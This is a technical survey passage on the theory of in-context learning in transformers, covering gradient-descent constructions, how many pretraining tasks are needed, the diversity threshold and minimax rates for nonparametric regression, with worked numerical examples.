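When each layer approximates a gradient step on a convex loss, the layers' errors at most add up, because a step with a small enough learning rate never moves two sets of weights further apart. The errors can grow exponentially with the transformer's depth if the loss is non-convex, as it is for a neural network.

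Other methods require much larger transformers. For Lasso, the number of layers grows as 1/ε instead of ln(1/ε), where ε is the permitted excess in Lasso's objective. If the largest eigenvalue is 2.5 and the weights have length 1, getting within 0.01 takes 1,001 layers by the general bound. When the data come from a sparse linear model, Bai and colleagues prove that the excess risk is of order σ² · s · ln(d)/k, where s is the number of inputs that matter and σ² is the noise variance. With s = 3 and d = 1,000, s · ln d is about 21, so the transformer can need far fewer examples than ordinary least squares, whose error is proportional to d.

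For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, the bound on the number of heads is of order d³k, where d is the number of variables and k is the number of examples. With 20 variables and 100 examples, that is 800,000 heads, ignoring constant factors. Bai and colleagues call their size bounds mild, which is fair for ridge regression but hardly for logistic regression.

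They also bound the excess risk after pretraining on N sequences. For linear regression it is at most of order

√(κ²d²/N) + dσ²/k,

up to logarithmic factors, provided that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss. Making the first term as small as the second requires N to be about κ²k²/σ⁴, or 440,000 for κ = 3, k = 221 and σ = 1. Bai and colleagues give a smaller figure, κ²k/σ², which doesn't follow from the bound as they state it.

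### Choosing between algorithms

The best ridge penalty is proportional to the variance of the label noise. If some prompts have noise with standard deviation 0.1 and others 0.5, their best penalties differ by a factor of 25, and no single penalty suits both.

Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that chooses a ridge penalty for each prompt. It fits K ridge regressions in parallel on one part of the examples and tests them on the rest. Three more layers then output a mixture of the best-performing regressions. The number of attention heads is proportional to K. For a mixture of K noise levels, the excess risk over the Bayes-optimal predictor is of order (ln K / k)^(1/3), so reducing the guaranteed excess risk tenfold takes a thousand times as many examples.

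In the experiments, a single trained transformer came close to the lowest possible error at both noise levels, and with 20 examples it did better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. But these results don't show that the transformer splits its examples into two parts as the construction does, because an exact Bayesian calculation, which weights the regressions by their posterior probabilities, would produce similar results.

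A transformer can also test the prompt before choosing a method. One attention layer with six heads can check whether every label is either 0 or 1. Later layers can then run logistic regression if so, and linear regression otherwise.

### A construction for general functions

Gradient descent has strong guarantees mainly for convex problems, which limits what a transformer can achieve by imitating it. In *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) avoid this limit by making the nonlinear part of the problem the same for every task. They build n fixed features whose weighted sums can approximate any function in the class. Each feature is an S-shaped function of one projection of the input. The transformer then only has to find the weights from the prompt, which it does by solving Lasso, a convex problem.

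For every function in the class and nearly every prompt, the expected squared error is at most of order

C(C + σ) · (√(ln k / k) + n/layers) + C² · ln 𝒩 / n.

C measures roughly how strongly the functions in the class oscillate, and 𝒩 is a covering number for pairs of a function and an input. The three parts of the bound come from too few examples, too few layers and too few features.

For C = σ = 1, ln 𝒩 = 100 and a target error of 0.1, the theorem requires 400 examples, about 1,000 extra numbers per token and 20,000 layers, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the target error quadruples the number of examples, whereas for least squares with noisy labels it only doubles it. The theorem is more general, but its rate is slower and it needs an implausibly deep network. Like the other constructions, it proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show whether training would find them.

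### What training finds in one linear layer

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that the weights of one linear attention layer trained on linear regression converge to a global minimum of the expected loss. This needed proof because the output depends on products of weight matrices, so the loss is not convex and gradient descent could get stuck. The proof assumes a suitable random start, an unlimited supply of prompts, and training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

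Suppose the inputs and task weights are standard normal, there is no label noise and each pretraining prompt has p examples. The trained layer then performs one gradient step from zero with learning rate

η = p/(p + d + 1).

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove that with such inputs no other weights for a single linear attention layer do better. With k examples at test time, the error on Garg and colleagues' scale is

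(1 − η)² + η²(d + 1)/k.

| k at test time (d = 20) | Pretrained with p = 40 | Pretrained with p = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.050 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.0072 |
| No limit | 0.12 | 0.0025 |

One part of the error shrinks as 1/k. The other part scales roughly as 1/p² and is fixed once pretraining ends, so a layer pretrained on short prompts gains little from very long ones. A layer pretrained on long prompts does worse on short ones because its learning rate is too high for them.

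One layer also needs far more examples than a full transformer. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model reached an error of 0.0006 with 40 examples. One layer would need about 35,000 to match that, both in pretraining prompts and at test time.

When inputs vary more in some directions than others, a plain gradient step gives the wrong weights even with unlimited examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the inputs have covariance matrix Λ, the step estimates Λw instead of the true weights w. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, the estimate of the first weight is four times too large relative to the second. Training corrects this by replacing the learning rate with a matrix that approximately inverts Λ.

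Like the fixed Γ in the first section's example, the correction works only for prompts with the same covariance as the pretraining prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on varied covariances would help. They proved that gradient flow still finds a global minimum, but the resulting layer still handles changes in covariance poorly.

A case with one input variable shows why. If half the prompts have inputs with variance 1 and the other half variance 4, and all prompts are very long, the best fixed multiplier is 17/65, or 0.26. The layer then outputs 26% of the correct answer on the low-variance prompts and 105% on the high-variance prompts. To get both right, it would have to divide by the variance of the inputs in each prompt.

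In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, larger transformers with softmax were more accurate under such changes, especially after training on varied covariances. Garg and colleagues' model, which was trained on only one covariance, matched least squares on strongly skewed inputs for up to ten examples, after which its error levelled off.

### What deeper models learn

No comparable theorem shows what training finds in a deep transformer, so the evidence is experimental. Von Oswald and colleagues first trained single linear layers on prompts with ten examples of ten variables each. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched those of the gradient-descent construction. Averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the researchers changed the range of the inputs, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse by the same amount.

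Models with several linear layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They closely matched a variant of gradient descent called GD++, in which each layer also multiplies every input by (I − γ Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ). This shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most. In the two-example prompt above, γ = 0.2 reduces the condition number from 6.9 to 1.8. With the best learning rate, each later step then leaves at most 29% of the remaining error instead of 75%.

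Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model must also use something faster than one plain gradient descent step per layer. At κ = 24, which is typical for 40 examples of 20 variables, twelve steps with the best fixed step size leave over a third of the initial error in the slowest direction. That direction alone would add about 0.007 to the average error, more than ten times the model's total average error.

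Softmax attention matches gradient descent less closely. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one single-head softmax layer could not match a gradient step. Two heads can approximate the step, because subtracting one head's output from the other's cancels most of the offset that softmax introduces.

The construction needs each input and its label in one token, but in language they are usually in separate tokens. A trained two-layer model apparently used its first layer to copy each label into the same token as its input. It then matched the loss of one gradient step, not two, so one of its layers was used only to prepare the data.

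### Softmax attention that looks up the answer

Training a single softmax layer on nonlinear functions can lead to a different method. Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, assume that every input is one of K well-separated prototypes and that each prompt has a new function assigning labels to them. They prove that gradient descent drives the expected loss close to zero, and that the trained layer gives almost all its attention to examples with the same prototype as the query, then outputs their label.

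The layer works for functions never seen in training because it has learned which inputs match and takes the labels from the prompt. Almost any function works if it is not too steep and gives different prototypes sufficiently different labels. Steeper functions produce larger gradients, which speed up training until the gradients are so large that the step size must be reduced.

The theorem requires prompts with a number of examples of order K³, mainly so that every prototype appears about equally often. For K = 100, that is on the order of a million examples. Looking up a label takes far fewer, since after 459 random examples the chance that the query's prototype is missing is already below 1%. The cubic requirement therefore seems to come from the proof. In an experiment with K = 4 and 100 examples per prompt, attention concentrated on the right examples, as the theory predicts.

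The absence of label noise and the small set of prototypes make lookup easy. Garg and colleagues' linear task is different because its inputs have 20 continuous dimensions, so no query closely resembles an example. To test whether the model relied on similar examples, they restricted all the examples to one orthant (a region where each coordinate has a fixed sign), while the query usually came from another. The error at k = 40 was 0.004, far lower than lookup would give.

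### Is it gradient descent?

Matching predictions cannot show which algorithm a transformer uses, because different algorithms can give the same predictions. Akyürek and colleagues found that a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares on noiseless functions of eight variables. With fewer than eight examples, many rules fit perfectly, and the transformer's predictions matched those of the rule with the smallest weights, which is the one least squares gives. But gradient descent from zero, run long enough, finds the same rule, and so does ridge regression as its penalty approaches zero.

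The algorithm that a model matched best also depended on its number of layers. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step but did not match it very closely. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues then trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities from a model's internal vectors. The probes could recover the sum of yᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. They did much worse on a model trained on a task that required no in-context learning. This is evidence that the model computes a rule from the examples, but it doesn't distinguish gradient descent from exact ridge regression, because both involve these quantities.

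Von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights themselves, which is stronger evidence, but only in small models with linear attention. In a model with five different layers, averaging the trained and constructed weights already increased the loss, although the two models' predictions still agreed.

The case for gradient descent is much weaker for pretrained language models. Li, Jiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues that found significant functional differences between in-context learning and standard gradient descent in practical settings. Two findings from the second section are also evidence against gradient descent. Random labels barely reduced accuracy in the experiments that Wies and colleagues cite, although a learner fitting a rule to those labels should do badly. Xie and colleagues found that the order of the examples mattered for their small transformer, whereas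 a gradient step on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. But gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time does depend on order.

Proponents of the gradient-descent view can answer some of these objections. Von Oswald and colleagues describe gradient descent as possibly one of many mechanisms, and expect their results on linear attention to explain "only a limited part of a complex process". In their account, early layers turn the inputs into useful features and later layers fit a small linear model to those features, so a language model doesn't have to imitate training all of its own weights. They tested this on sine waves, where a transformer with one attention layer closely matched a network whose output layer took one gradient step. Shuffled or random labels would still be a problem for this account if the model only fit the examples, but the model could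 combine fitting with identifying the task.

The broader claim is harder to test because it doesn't specify the features. Von Oswald and colleagues show that one gradient step on suitable features is the same as averaging the labels with weights that depend on each input's similarity to the query. The lookup that Li, Duan and Liang analyse also fits this description if the features make different prototypes orthogonal. Because the claim covers both lookup and linear regression, it gives little information about how many examples a model needs until someone specifies the features.

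For sample complexity, it matters more whether the model's predictions still match a known method on new kinds of prompt. Garg and colleagues' model stopped matching least squares when they changed the scale of the inputs. With 40 examples, its error rose from 0.0006 to 0.58 when the inputs were three times as large, and to 0.30 when they were a third as large. Least squares has zero error in both cases, so its sample complexity describes the model only near the input scale used in training.

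## How many tasks must pretraining contain?

Garg and colleagues trained their transformer on 32 million prompts, each with a new linear function. If pretraining instead reuses a small set of M tasks, a model can reach a low loss by memorizing them. It may then fail on every task outside the set, no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

### Two ways to fit the same training data

For linear regression, the memorizing solution and the general one both have exact formulas. Suppose each training sequence uses one of M weight vectors w₁, …, w_M, all equally likely, and the labels have normal noise with variance σ². The Bayes-optimal predictor for this pretraining distribution uses a weighted average of the M vectors,

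ŵ = Σᵢ πᵢ wᵢ, with πᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / (2σ²)),

where j runs over the examples in the prompt. This is pure task identification, because the prompt affects only how much weight each known vector gets.

If the M vectors are a random sample from a standard normal distribution, the Bayes-optimal predictor for that whole distribution is ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

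where the rows of X are the inputs in the prompt and y lists their labels. This formula does not refer to the training tasks at all.

Like any mixture that lacks the true task, the memorizing predictor converges to the closest training task. If the training tasks are the lines y = x and y = −x and the prompt comes from y = 0.4x, its predicted slope moves from the average of 0 to 1 as examples accumulate, and its squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.36. With noise variance σ² = 0.25 and standard normal inputs, ridge regression has an error of about 0.0025 after 100 examples.

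A longer list of training tasks helps the memorizing predictor only if some of them are close to the new task, and in high dimensions that requires an enormous list. Suppose the new task is a typical one with d standard normal weights, and a training task counts as close if its squared distance from the new task is at most a tenth of the new task's squared length. For the list to contain one close task on average, M must be about 50,000 for d = 8, 700 million for d = 16 and 10¹⁷ for d = 32.

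### The diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which of the two predictors a transformer learns. Their tasks had eight input variables, a noise variance of 0.25 and up to 16 examples per prompt. They drew M weight vectors once, then trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences that used only those vectors, with fresh inputs and noise in each sequence. They repeated this with M up to about a million.

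With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor. It was close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression and did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks.

To see where this change was heading, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences while keeping M fixed. The extra sequences moved the model away from ridge regression when M was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), but closer to it when M was above the threshold, even on the training tasks. The result above the threshold is unexpected because training on more sequences repeats each task more often, which should favour memorization, and the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss.

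A model can be useful even when it is pretrained on fewer tasks than the threshold. With 1,024 tasks, the transformer outperformed the memorizing predictor on new tasks, though it did worse than ridge regression.

The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 inputs, so it grew roughly in proportion to d. The number of tasks that the memorizing predictor needs, by contrast, grows exponentially with d. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

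Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because a Bayesian whose prior is the pretraining distribution would use the memorizing predictor. The transformer departs from that predictor, which raises its training loss but improves its performance on new tasks. The label depends on the prior, since ridge regression is the Bayesian predictor when the weights are normally distributed.

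### Later explanations of the threshold

One explanation, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) suggests, is that the model may lack the capacity to encode a complicated prior over many tasks, and so learns a simpler one that covers more of the task space. The lower threshold for small transformers is consistent with this.

Raventós and colleagues also tested a memorizing predictor with a blurred memory, replacing each remembered task with a small normal distribution around it and choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so blurred memory doesn't fully explain its performance. Storage alone seems unlikely to be the limit, because 32,768 tasks with eight weights each amount to 262,144 numbers, and the transformer has roughly 1.6 million weights. Comparing a prompt with all those tasks in a single pass is probably harder than storing them.

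When Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers four times as long, the threshold did not move, which suggests that the models above it were not simply stopped before they could memorize their tasks. For most values of M below the threshold, a model came closest to ridge regression after a number of steps proportional to M^0.47, and then drifted towards memorization. By that rule, four times as many tasks would require only about twice as many steps. The rule broke down above 1,024 tasks, where the models kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also finds that, near the threshold, the switch to memorization does not come near the end of training, whereas it should if training had merely stopped too early.

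Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, keep the Bayesian account but apply it to the predictors themselves. They model a transformer's output as an average of the memorizing and general predictors, weighted by their posterior probabilities. These probabilities depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is.

In a simplified version, suppose the memorizing predictor saves Δ nats per training sequence but takes C more nats to describe. After N sequences its log-odds are NΔ − C, so it becomes the more probable of the two predictors once N exceeds C/Δ. If each of 1,000 tasks takes 100 nats to describe and Δ is 0.01, the switch comes after 10 million sequences. More tasks raise C and also lower Δ, because the two predictors become more alike, so the switching point grows more than proportionally with the number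 of tasks, M. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this in trained transformers. Their full model, with three fitted parameters, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly in linear regression and two other settings.

On this account, the threshold depends on how long training lasts, and at intermediate values of M a model can learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold that did not change when training was four times as long, unless models above the threshold take far longer still to lose the ability.

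*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence of stages for documents generated from a set of topics. The amount of data needed to specialize grows with the number of topics, while the amount needed for in-context learning does not. This is because the extra loss from not yet knowing the topics equals the number of parameters in the data source divided by twice the number of training tokens. With 1,000 topics of 500 parameters each, it takes 25 million tokens to bring that loss down to 0.01. With enough topics, the general solution therefore appears first, and it lasts longer the more topics there are.

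### A bound for one layer of linear attention

The threshold comes from experiments, and no theorem derives it for a deep transformer. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound for a single linear attention layer, written as one gradient step with a d × d matrix of learning rates. Training takes one gradient step on each of M independent tasks. Each task supplies one sequence with p examples and a query, so M = N. The task weights are independent normal variables.

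The benchmark is the best possible matrix for prompts of length p. Up to a constant factor, the excess risk is at most a term that shrinks exponentially during training, plus

(variance of a label) · D_eff · ln M / M.

D_eff is the effective dimension,

D_eff = Σᵢ Σⱼ min(1, (γM/ln M)² λᵢ² μⱼ²),

where γ is the initial learning rate, λᵢ is the variance of the inputs in direction i, and μⱼ is the mean square, in direction j, of the averaged products yx that the layer computes from its prompt. Each pair of directions corresponds to one entry of the matrix. A pair adds at most 1 to the sum, and much less if the data hardly vary in those directions.

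If inputs vary equally in all directions and M is large, D_eff is d², and the second term is of order d²/M up to logarithms. With 20 input dimensions, reducing this term to a tenth of the label variance takes about 43,000 tasks, ignoring constants but not the logarithm. Wu and colleagues describe the number of tasks as independent of dimension, which is true only when the variance is concentrated in a few directions. If the variance halves from each direction to the next, the bound is of order (p² + ln²(M/ln M)) · ln M / M. With p = 20 and 1.4 million tasks, this is about 0.005 for both 20 and 20,000 input dimensions.

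Wu and colleagues also compare the layer, with its matrix already optimal, to ridge regression with the best penalty. The two have the same excess error up to a constant factor if test prompts are about as long as training prompts and label noise is at least comparable to the signal. With 20 inputs, 40 examples and equal noise and signal, the best layer has an error of 0.51 and ridge regression about 0.41, scaled so that always answering zero has an error of 1. Without noise, which violates the assumption, the errors are 0.34 and 0.

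The layer also fails to match ridge regression when test prompts differ in length from pretraining prompts. Suppose the variance of the inputs in direction i is i⁻². If the layer is pretrained on prompts of p examples and tested on prompts of k examples, with k much smaller than p, its error is larger than that of ridge regression by a factor of about √(p/k). A layer pretrained on 400 examples per prompt and tested on 25 would have about four times the error of ridge regression.

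### Does the number of tasks grow as d or as d²?

Li and colleagues measured how a 12-layer transformer's error on unseen tasks depends on M, the number of training tasks. They trained on noiseless linear functions of d = 5, 10 or 20 inputs, with M equal to d², 2d² or 5d², so M ranged from 25 to 2,000. Each task had an unlimited supply of sequences, so any extra error on new tasks came from having too few training tasks.

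The error curves for the three dimensions coincided when plotted against k/d, as long as M/d² was the same. A learner with 20-dimensional inputs thus needed 16 times as many tasks as one with 5-dimensional inputs. Changing the number of weights in the transformer by a factor of up to 64 made little difference, although standard bounds grow with that number.

Li and colleagues argue that about d tasks should be enough. If task weights have covariance Σ, the best predictor is

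ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

so a learner that knows the rule is linear only has to estimate Σ and the noise variance. With a number of tasks proportional to d, the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the training tasks is close enough to Σ in every direction for the resulting predictor to work nearly as well. They conclude that ordinary pretraining may use more tasks than necessary. Without noise the case is even stronger, since with k ≥ d examples the formula returns the exact weights whatever Σ is. A transformer has to discover that the rule is linear, though, which the argument takes for granted.

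Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, treat the number of tasks, M, separately from the number of sequences, N. They calculate the error of a linear attention layer as the input dimension d grows, with prompt length and M proportional to d, and N proportional to d². Part of the derivation is heuristic, but the results agree closely with simulations.

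The layer needs on the order of d² sequences because it has about d² weights to fit, but it needs only on the order of d tasks. If the number of tasks M is less than d, the training tasks span only M of the d directions, and training gives the layer no information about the rest. Without label noise, and with very long prompts and many sequences, the error on new tasks exceeds the error on training tasks by exactly 1 − M/d. This gap is 0.75 for M = 5 and d = 20, and it reaches zero at M = d. With prompts of ordinary length, the gap shrinks in proportion to d/M once M is large.

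This explains the d² in Wu and colleagues' bound, where every sequence has its own task, so the number of sequences is also the number of tasks and has to meet both requirements. It doesn't explain Li and colleagues' result, because their model had unlimited sequences. Raventós and colleagues' threshold also grew in proportion to d. But the two studies measure different things, and Li and colleagues' transformers may still have been partly memorizing, because they were trained on far fewer tasks than Raventós and colleagues' thresholds. Neither study covers enough dimensions to settle the question.

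The linear layer's threshold is also far lower than the transformer's, at about 8 tasks for eight inputs compared with more than 16,000. A single linear layer cannot store a list of tasks and compare them with the prompt, so it cannot implement the memorizing predictor. When Lu and colleagues trained small softmax transformers, the gap in performance between new and training tasks closed at a value of M somewhat below d. This gap measures how well the models handle new tasks, not whether further training would push them towards memorization.

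### Which tasks, as well as how many

These results assume that test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Azizian and Hasan found that heavy-tailed pretraining distributions help with unusual tasks. They also prove a bound on the difference between a model's expected loss and its training loss. The bound shrinks as 1/√M but grows at least as fast as √p, where p is the number of examples per sequence, so M must be much larger than p to keep the bound small.

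Heavier tails in the task distribution make the bound worse at high confidence. If the distribution has q finite moments, the bound grows as δ^(−1/q) for small δ. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies it by 10 when q = 2 but only by 1.6 when q = 10. In the paper's linear regression experiments, heavy-tailed pretraining lost its advantage on distant tasks when training tasks were few.

Pretraining also needs more tasks when later values in a sequence depend more strongly on earlier ones. On random processes with strong dependence, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, but with weaker dependence the error barely changed.

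Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extend the theory of Lu and colleagues to training and test tasks with different covariances. A simplified version of their misalignment measure is

tr(C_test · C_train⁻¹) / d,

which is large when test tasks vary most in directions where training tasks vary little. Suppose the training tasks have variance 1.6 in one direction and 0.4 in the other. The measure is 1 if the test tasks have the same variances and 2.1 if the two variances are swapped. If all the test variance is in the stronger direction, it is 0.63, so such tasks are easier than the training distribution itself.

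Their full measure also accounts for the limited numbers of tasks and examples. In an experiment with a two-layer softmax transformer, its rank correlation with the model's error across test distributions was 0.99. The simplified version reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power in that experiment came from comparing directions.

They find that adding training tasks can increase the error when the test tasks are poorly aligned with the training distribution. When M is small relative to d, pretraining can work better on tasks more concentrated in a few directions than the test tasks are, because the layer then learns those directions well rather than all directions badly. This advantage fades as M grows.

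### Trading tasks, sequences and examples

Lu and colleagues' theory shows how far sequences can replace tasks. With very long prompts, M > d and N > d², the linear layer's excess error over the label noise is

σ² · M/(M − d) · d²/(N − d²).

For d = 20, in units of the noise variance, this gives:

| Distinct tasks | 800 sequences | 4,400 sequences | 40,400 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
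| 200 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| A new task in every sequence | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

Once there are 40 tasks, adding new ones can at most halve the error, while adding sequences from the same 40 can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. With 20 tasks or fewer, no number of sequences or examples is enough. If a deep transformer is pretrained on fewer tasks than Raventós and colleagues' threshold, more sequences from the same tasks worsen its performance on new tasks. The length of training sequences also matters, but under Wakayama and Suzuki's bound, longer sequences can only partly make up for having fewer of them.

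Pretraining can reduce the number of examples a prompt needs if the tasks have something in common. Suppose every task has 20 inputs and the weight vectors of all tasks lie in the same five-dimensional subspace. Five independent training tasks are enough to identify the subspace, and a model that has learned the subspace can determine a new task from 5 noiseless examples instead of 20. With noisy labels and a long prompt, the error of least squares falls from about 20σ²/k to 5σ²/k. Further pretraining cannot replace the remaining examples, because the five coordinates of a new task are independent of the training data. A model that relies on the subspace will also mispredict any task outside it, even with a very long prompt.

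## Can in-context learning reach the best possible error rate?

Ordinary least squares can reach an error of order 1/k because a linear task has a fixed number of weights. Many tasks can't be described by a fixed number of weights, so nonparametric regression assumes only that the function linking inputs to labels is smooth. Statisticians have long known the minimax rate for this setting, which is the fastest that any method's worst-case error can shrink. Several papers since 2024 prove that a frozen transformer can match this rate.

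### Where the rate comes from

The usual measure of smoothness is the Hölder exponent α. For α up to 1, moving the input a distance r changes the function's value by at most a constant times r^α. For α above 1 and up to 2, the function must have first derivatives, and these change by at most a constant times r^(α−1) over that distance. With α = 2, for example, the slope cannot change abruptly. Larger values of α put the same kind of limit on higher derivatives.

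A natural way to predict the label of a query is to fit a simple curve to the examples within some distance h of it. If k inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube, about k·h^d of them fall in this window. Label noise then contributes a squared error of about 1/(k·h^d). The fitted curve also misses the true function by about h^α, which contributes h^(2α). Widening the window reduces the first error and increases the second. They balance at h = k^(−1/(2α+d)), where both are of order

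k^(−2α/(2α+d)).

With α = 2, d = 4 and k = 10,000, the window is about 0.32 wide and contains about 100 examples. The other roughly 9,900 examples do not affect the prediction. Both errors are about 0.01.

The same balance shows why no method can do better on every function in the class. We can divide the cube into cells of width h and give each cell a bump that points either up or down, with height h^α (about the most that the smoothness condition allows). Each example in a cell gives on the order of h^(2α) nats of evidence about the direction of its bump, and the cell has about k·h^d examples. At the balancing value of h, this totals about one nat per cell, so any learner gets a sizeable share of the directions wrong, and each mistake causes a squared error of order h^(2α).

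| Smoothness α | Inputs d | Minimax rate | Increase in k that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | k^(−4/5) | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 4 | k^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 1 | 4 | k^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 2 | 20 | k^(−1/6) | 64 times |

### Learned features and one attention layer

Kim and colleagues assume that every task is a weighted sum of the same basis functions, with its own coefficients. Their main example uses B-splines, which are smooth bumps of various widths and positions. In their model, a deep network turns each input into m features that approximate the first m basis functions, and a linear attention layer estimates the coefficients from the prompt.

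A single layer is enough because, when the basis functions are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, each function's coefficient is the average of the label times the function's value. Linear attention can estimate this coefficient by averaging over the examples. When the features are correlated, the matrix Γ corrects for the correlation, as it does in linear regression.

Pretraining uses M tasks with one sequence each, and the error is at most of order

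m^(−2α/d) + (m ln m)/k + (m² ln m)/M.

The first term is the error from using only m features. These features divide the input space into roughly m cells of width m^(−1/d), which leaves a squared error of about m^(−2α/d). The second term comes from estimating m coefficients using k noisy examples. The third comes from learning Γ, which has m² entries, from M tasks.

With α = 2, d = 4 and k = 10,000, the best m is about 100, and reaching the rate requires about a million tasks. The first term is then 0.01, but the other two are each about 0.046 because of the logarithms, not counting any unknown constants. With only 1,000 tasks, the error bound stays at about 0.1 or more however long the prompt is.

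The bound matches the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor. It holds when the inputs cover the whole cube, the noise is bounded, and the coefficients are independent with variances that fall at a set rate. Kim and colleagues extend it to functions that are smoother in some directions than in others. If a function of 20 inputs has smoothness 2 in two directions and 36 in the other 18, halving the error takes 3.4 times as many examples, rather than 64 times as many if the smoothness were 2 in every direction.

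The result does not cover functions whose roughness is concentrated in a few places, where a good method would choose its features to suit the function. Kim and colleagues argue that no frozen model can do this because it cannot update its weights. That is true of their architecture, in which attention only combines fixed features linearly, but not of transformers in general. Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that runs Lasso on the prompt, so it can select different features for different tasks without changing its weights.

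### When pretraining makes the class smaller

Pretraining can also make a task easier than its smoothness suggests. Suppose the basis functions have smoothness only τ < α, but the coefficients shrink fast enough that m of the functions still approximate any task to within a squared error of m^(−2α/d). A learner that doesn't know the basis can rely only on smoothness τ, so its minimax rate is k^(−2τ/(2τ+d)). Kim and colleagues prove that a model that has learned the basis in pretraining reaches the faster rate k^(−2α/(2α+d)), up to a logarithmic factor.

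For τ = 1, α = 2 and d = 4, this improves the rate from k^(−1/3) to k^(−1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes 10,000 examples instead of a million. This doesn't contradict the minimax lower bound, because that bound applies to the broader class, and the model has learned during pretraining which much smaller class the tasks come from.

Learning the basis is expensive, however. The proof requires about k⁴ tasks in this example, or 10¹⁶ for prompts of 10,000 examples. To find out how many are necessary, Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for any method that receives M pretraining tasks with k examples each. Its error on the worst new task is at least of order

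k^(−2α/(2α+d)) + (kM)^(−2τ/(2τ+d)).

No amount of pretraining removes the first term. The second becomes negligible once M reaches about k^(1/2), or 100 tasks in the example. The true number of tasks needed lies somewhere between the 100 that the lower bound requires and the 10¹⁶ that the upper bound requires, but nobody knows where. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave open whether any method attains the lower bound. They also relate the need for many tasks to the diversity threshold that Raventós and colleagues observed, but the bounds are too far apart to predict where a threshold should fall.

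### A much smaller transformer

Kim and colleagues' network grows with the prompt length it is designed for, because it needs more features to reach a smaller error. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the transformer fit a polynomial around each query, much like the curve-fitting method above.

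A local polynomial can be much more accurate than an average of nearby labels. Suppose the only two examples near a query lie 0.1 and 0.3 to its right, with labels 2.2 and 2.6. Their average is 2.4, but a straight line through them gives 2.0 at the query, which is exactly right if the true function is that line.

Ching and colleagues' transformer does this in three stages:

1. Three blocks (each an attention layer followed by a small network) measure every input's position relative to the query and compute a weight that falls to zero at the edge of the window. The formula for the weight is (1 − distance)², with distance measured in window widths. Its square root is piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can compute it exactly.
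2. About ln k further blocks compute powers and products of those positions and multiply them by the square roots of the weights.
3. About ln k more blocks run gradient descent on the resulting weighted least-squares problem, using the attention construction described earlier. The constant term of the fitted polynomial is the prediction.

A small number of gradient steps is enough because, with high probability, the problem's condition number stays below a fixed limit as k grows. Each step then removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction were one half, 14 steps would bring the error below 1/10,000 of its starting value.

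The number of weights therefore grows only as ln k. It grows as k^(d/(2α+d)) in Kim and colleagues' construction, and as k in a 2025 construction by Shen, Hsu and colleagues that averages nearby labels and covers only α up to 1. A smaller class of networks takes less data to search, so the required pretraining also falls, to about

k^(2α/(2α+d)) · ln³k sequences,

each with its own task. For α = 2, d = 4 and k = 10,000, that is about 78,000 sequences, compared with 9.2 million under Kim and colleagues' condition when it includes the logarithm. Both figures leave out constants.

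The growth rates don't show which network is smaller for a realistic prompt, because they leave out the constants. With α = 2 and d = 4, the dimensions that Ching and colleagues specify give each block about 139,000 weights. Kim and colleagues' k^(1/2) does not reach that number until k is about 19 billion, but their construction has an unknown constant of its own.

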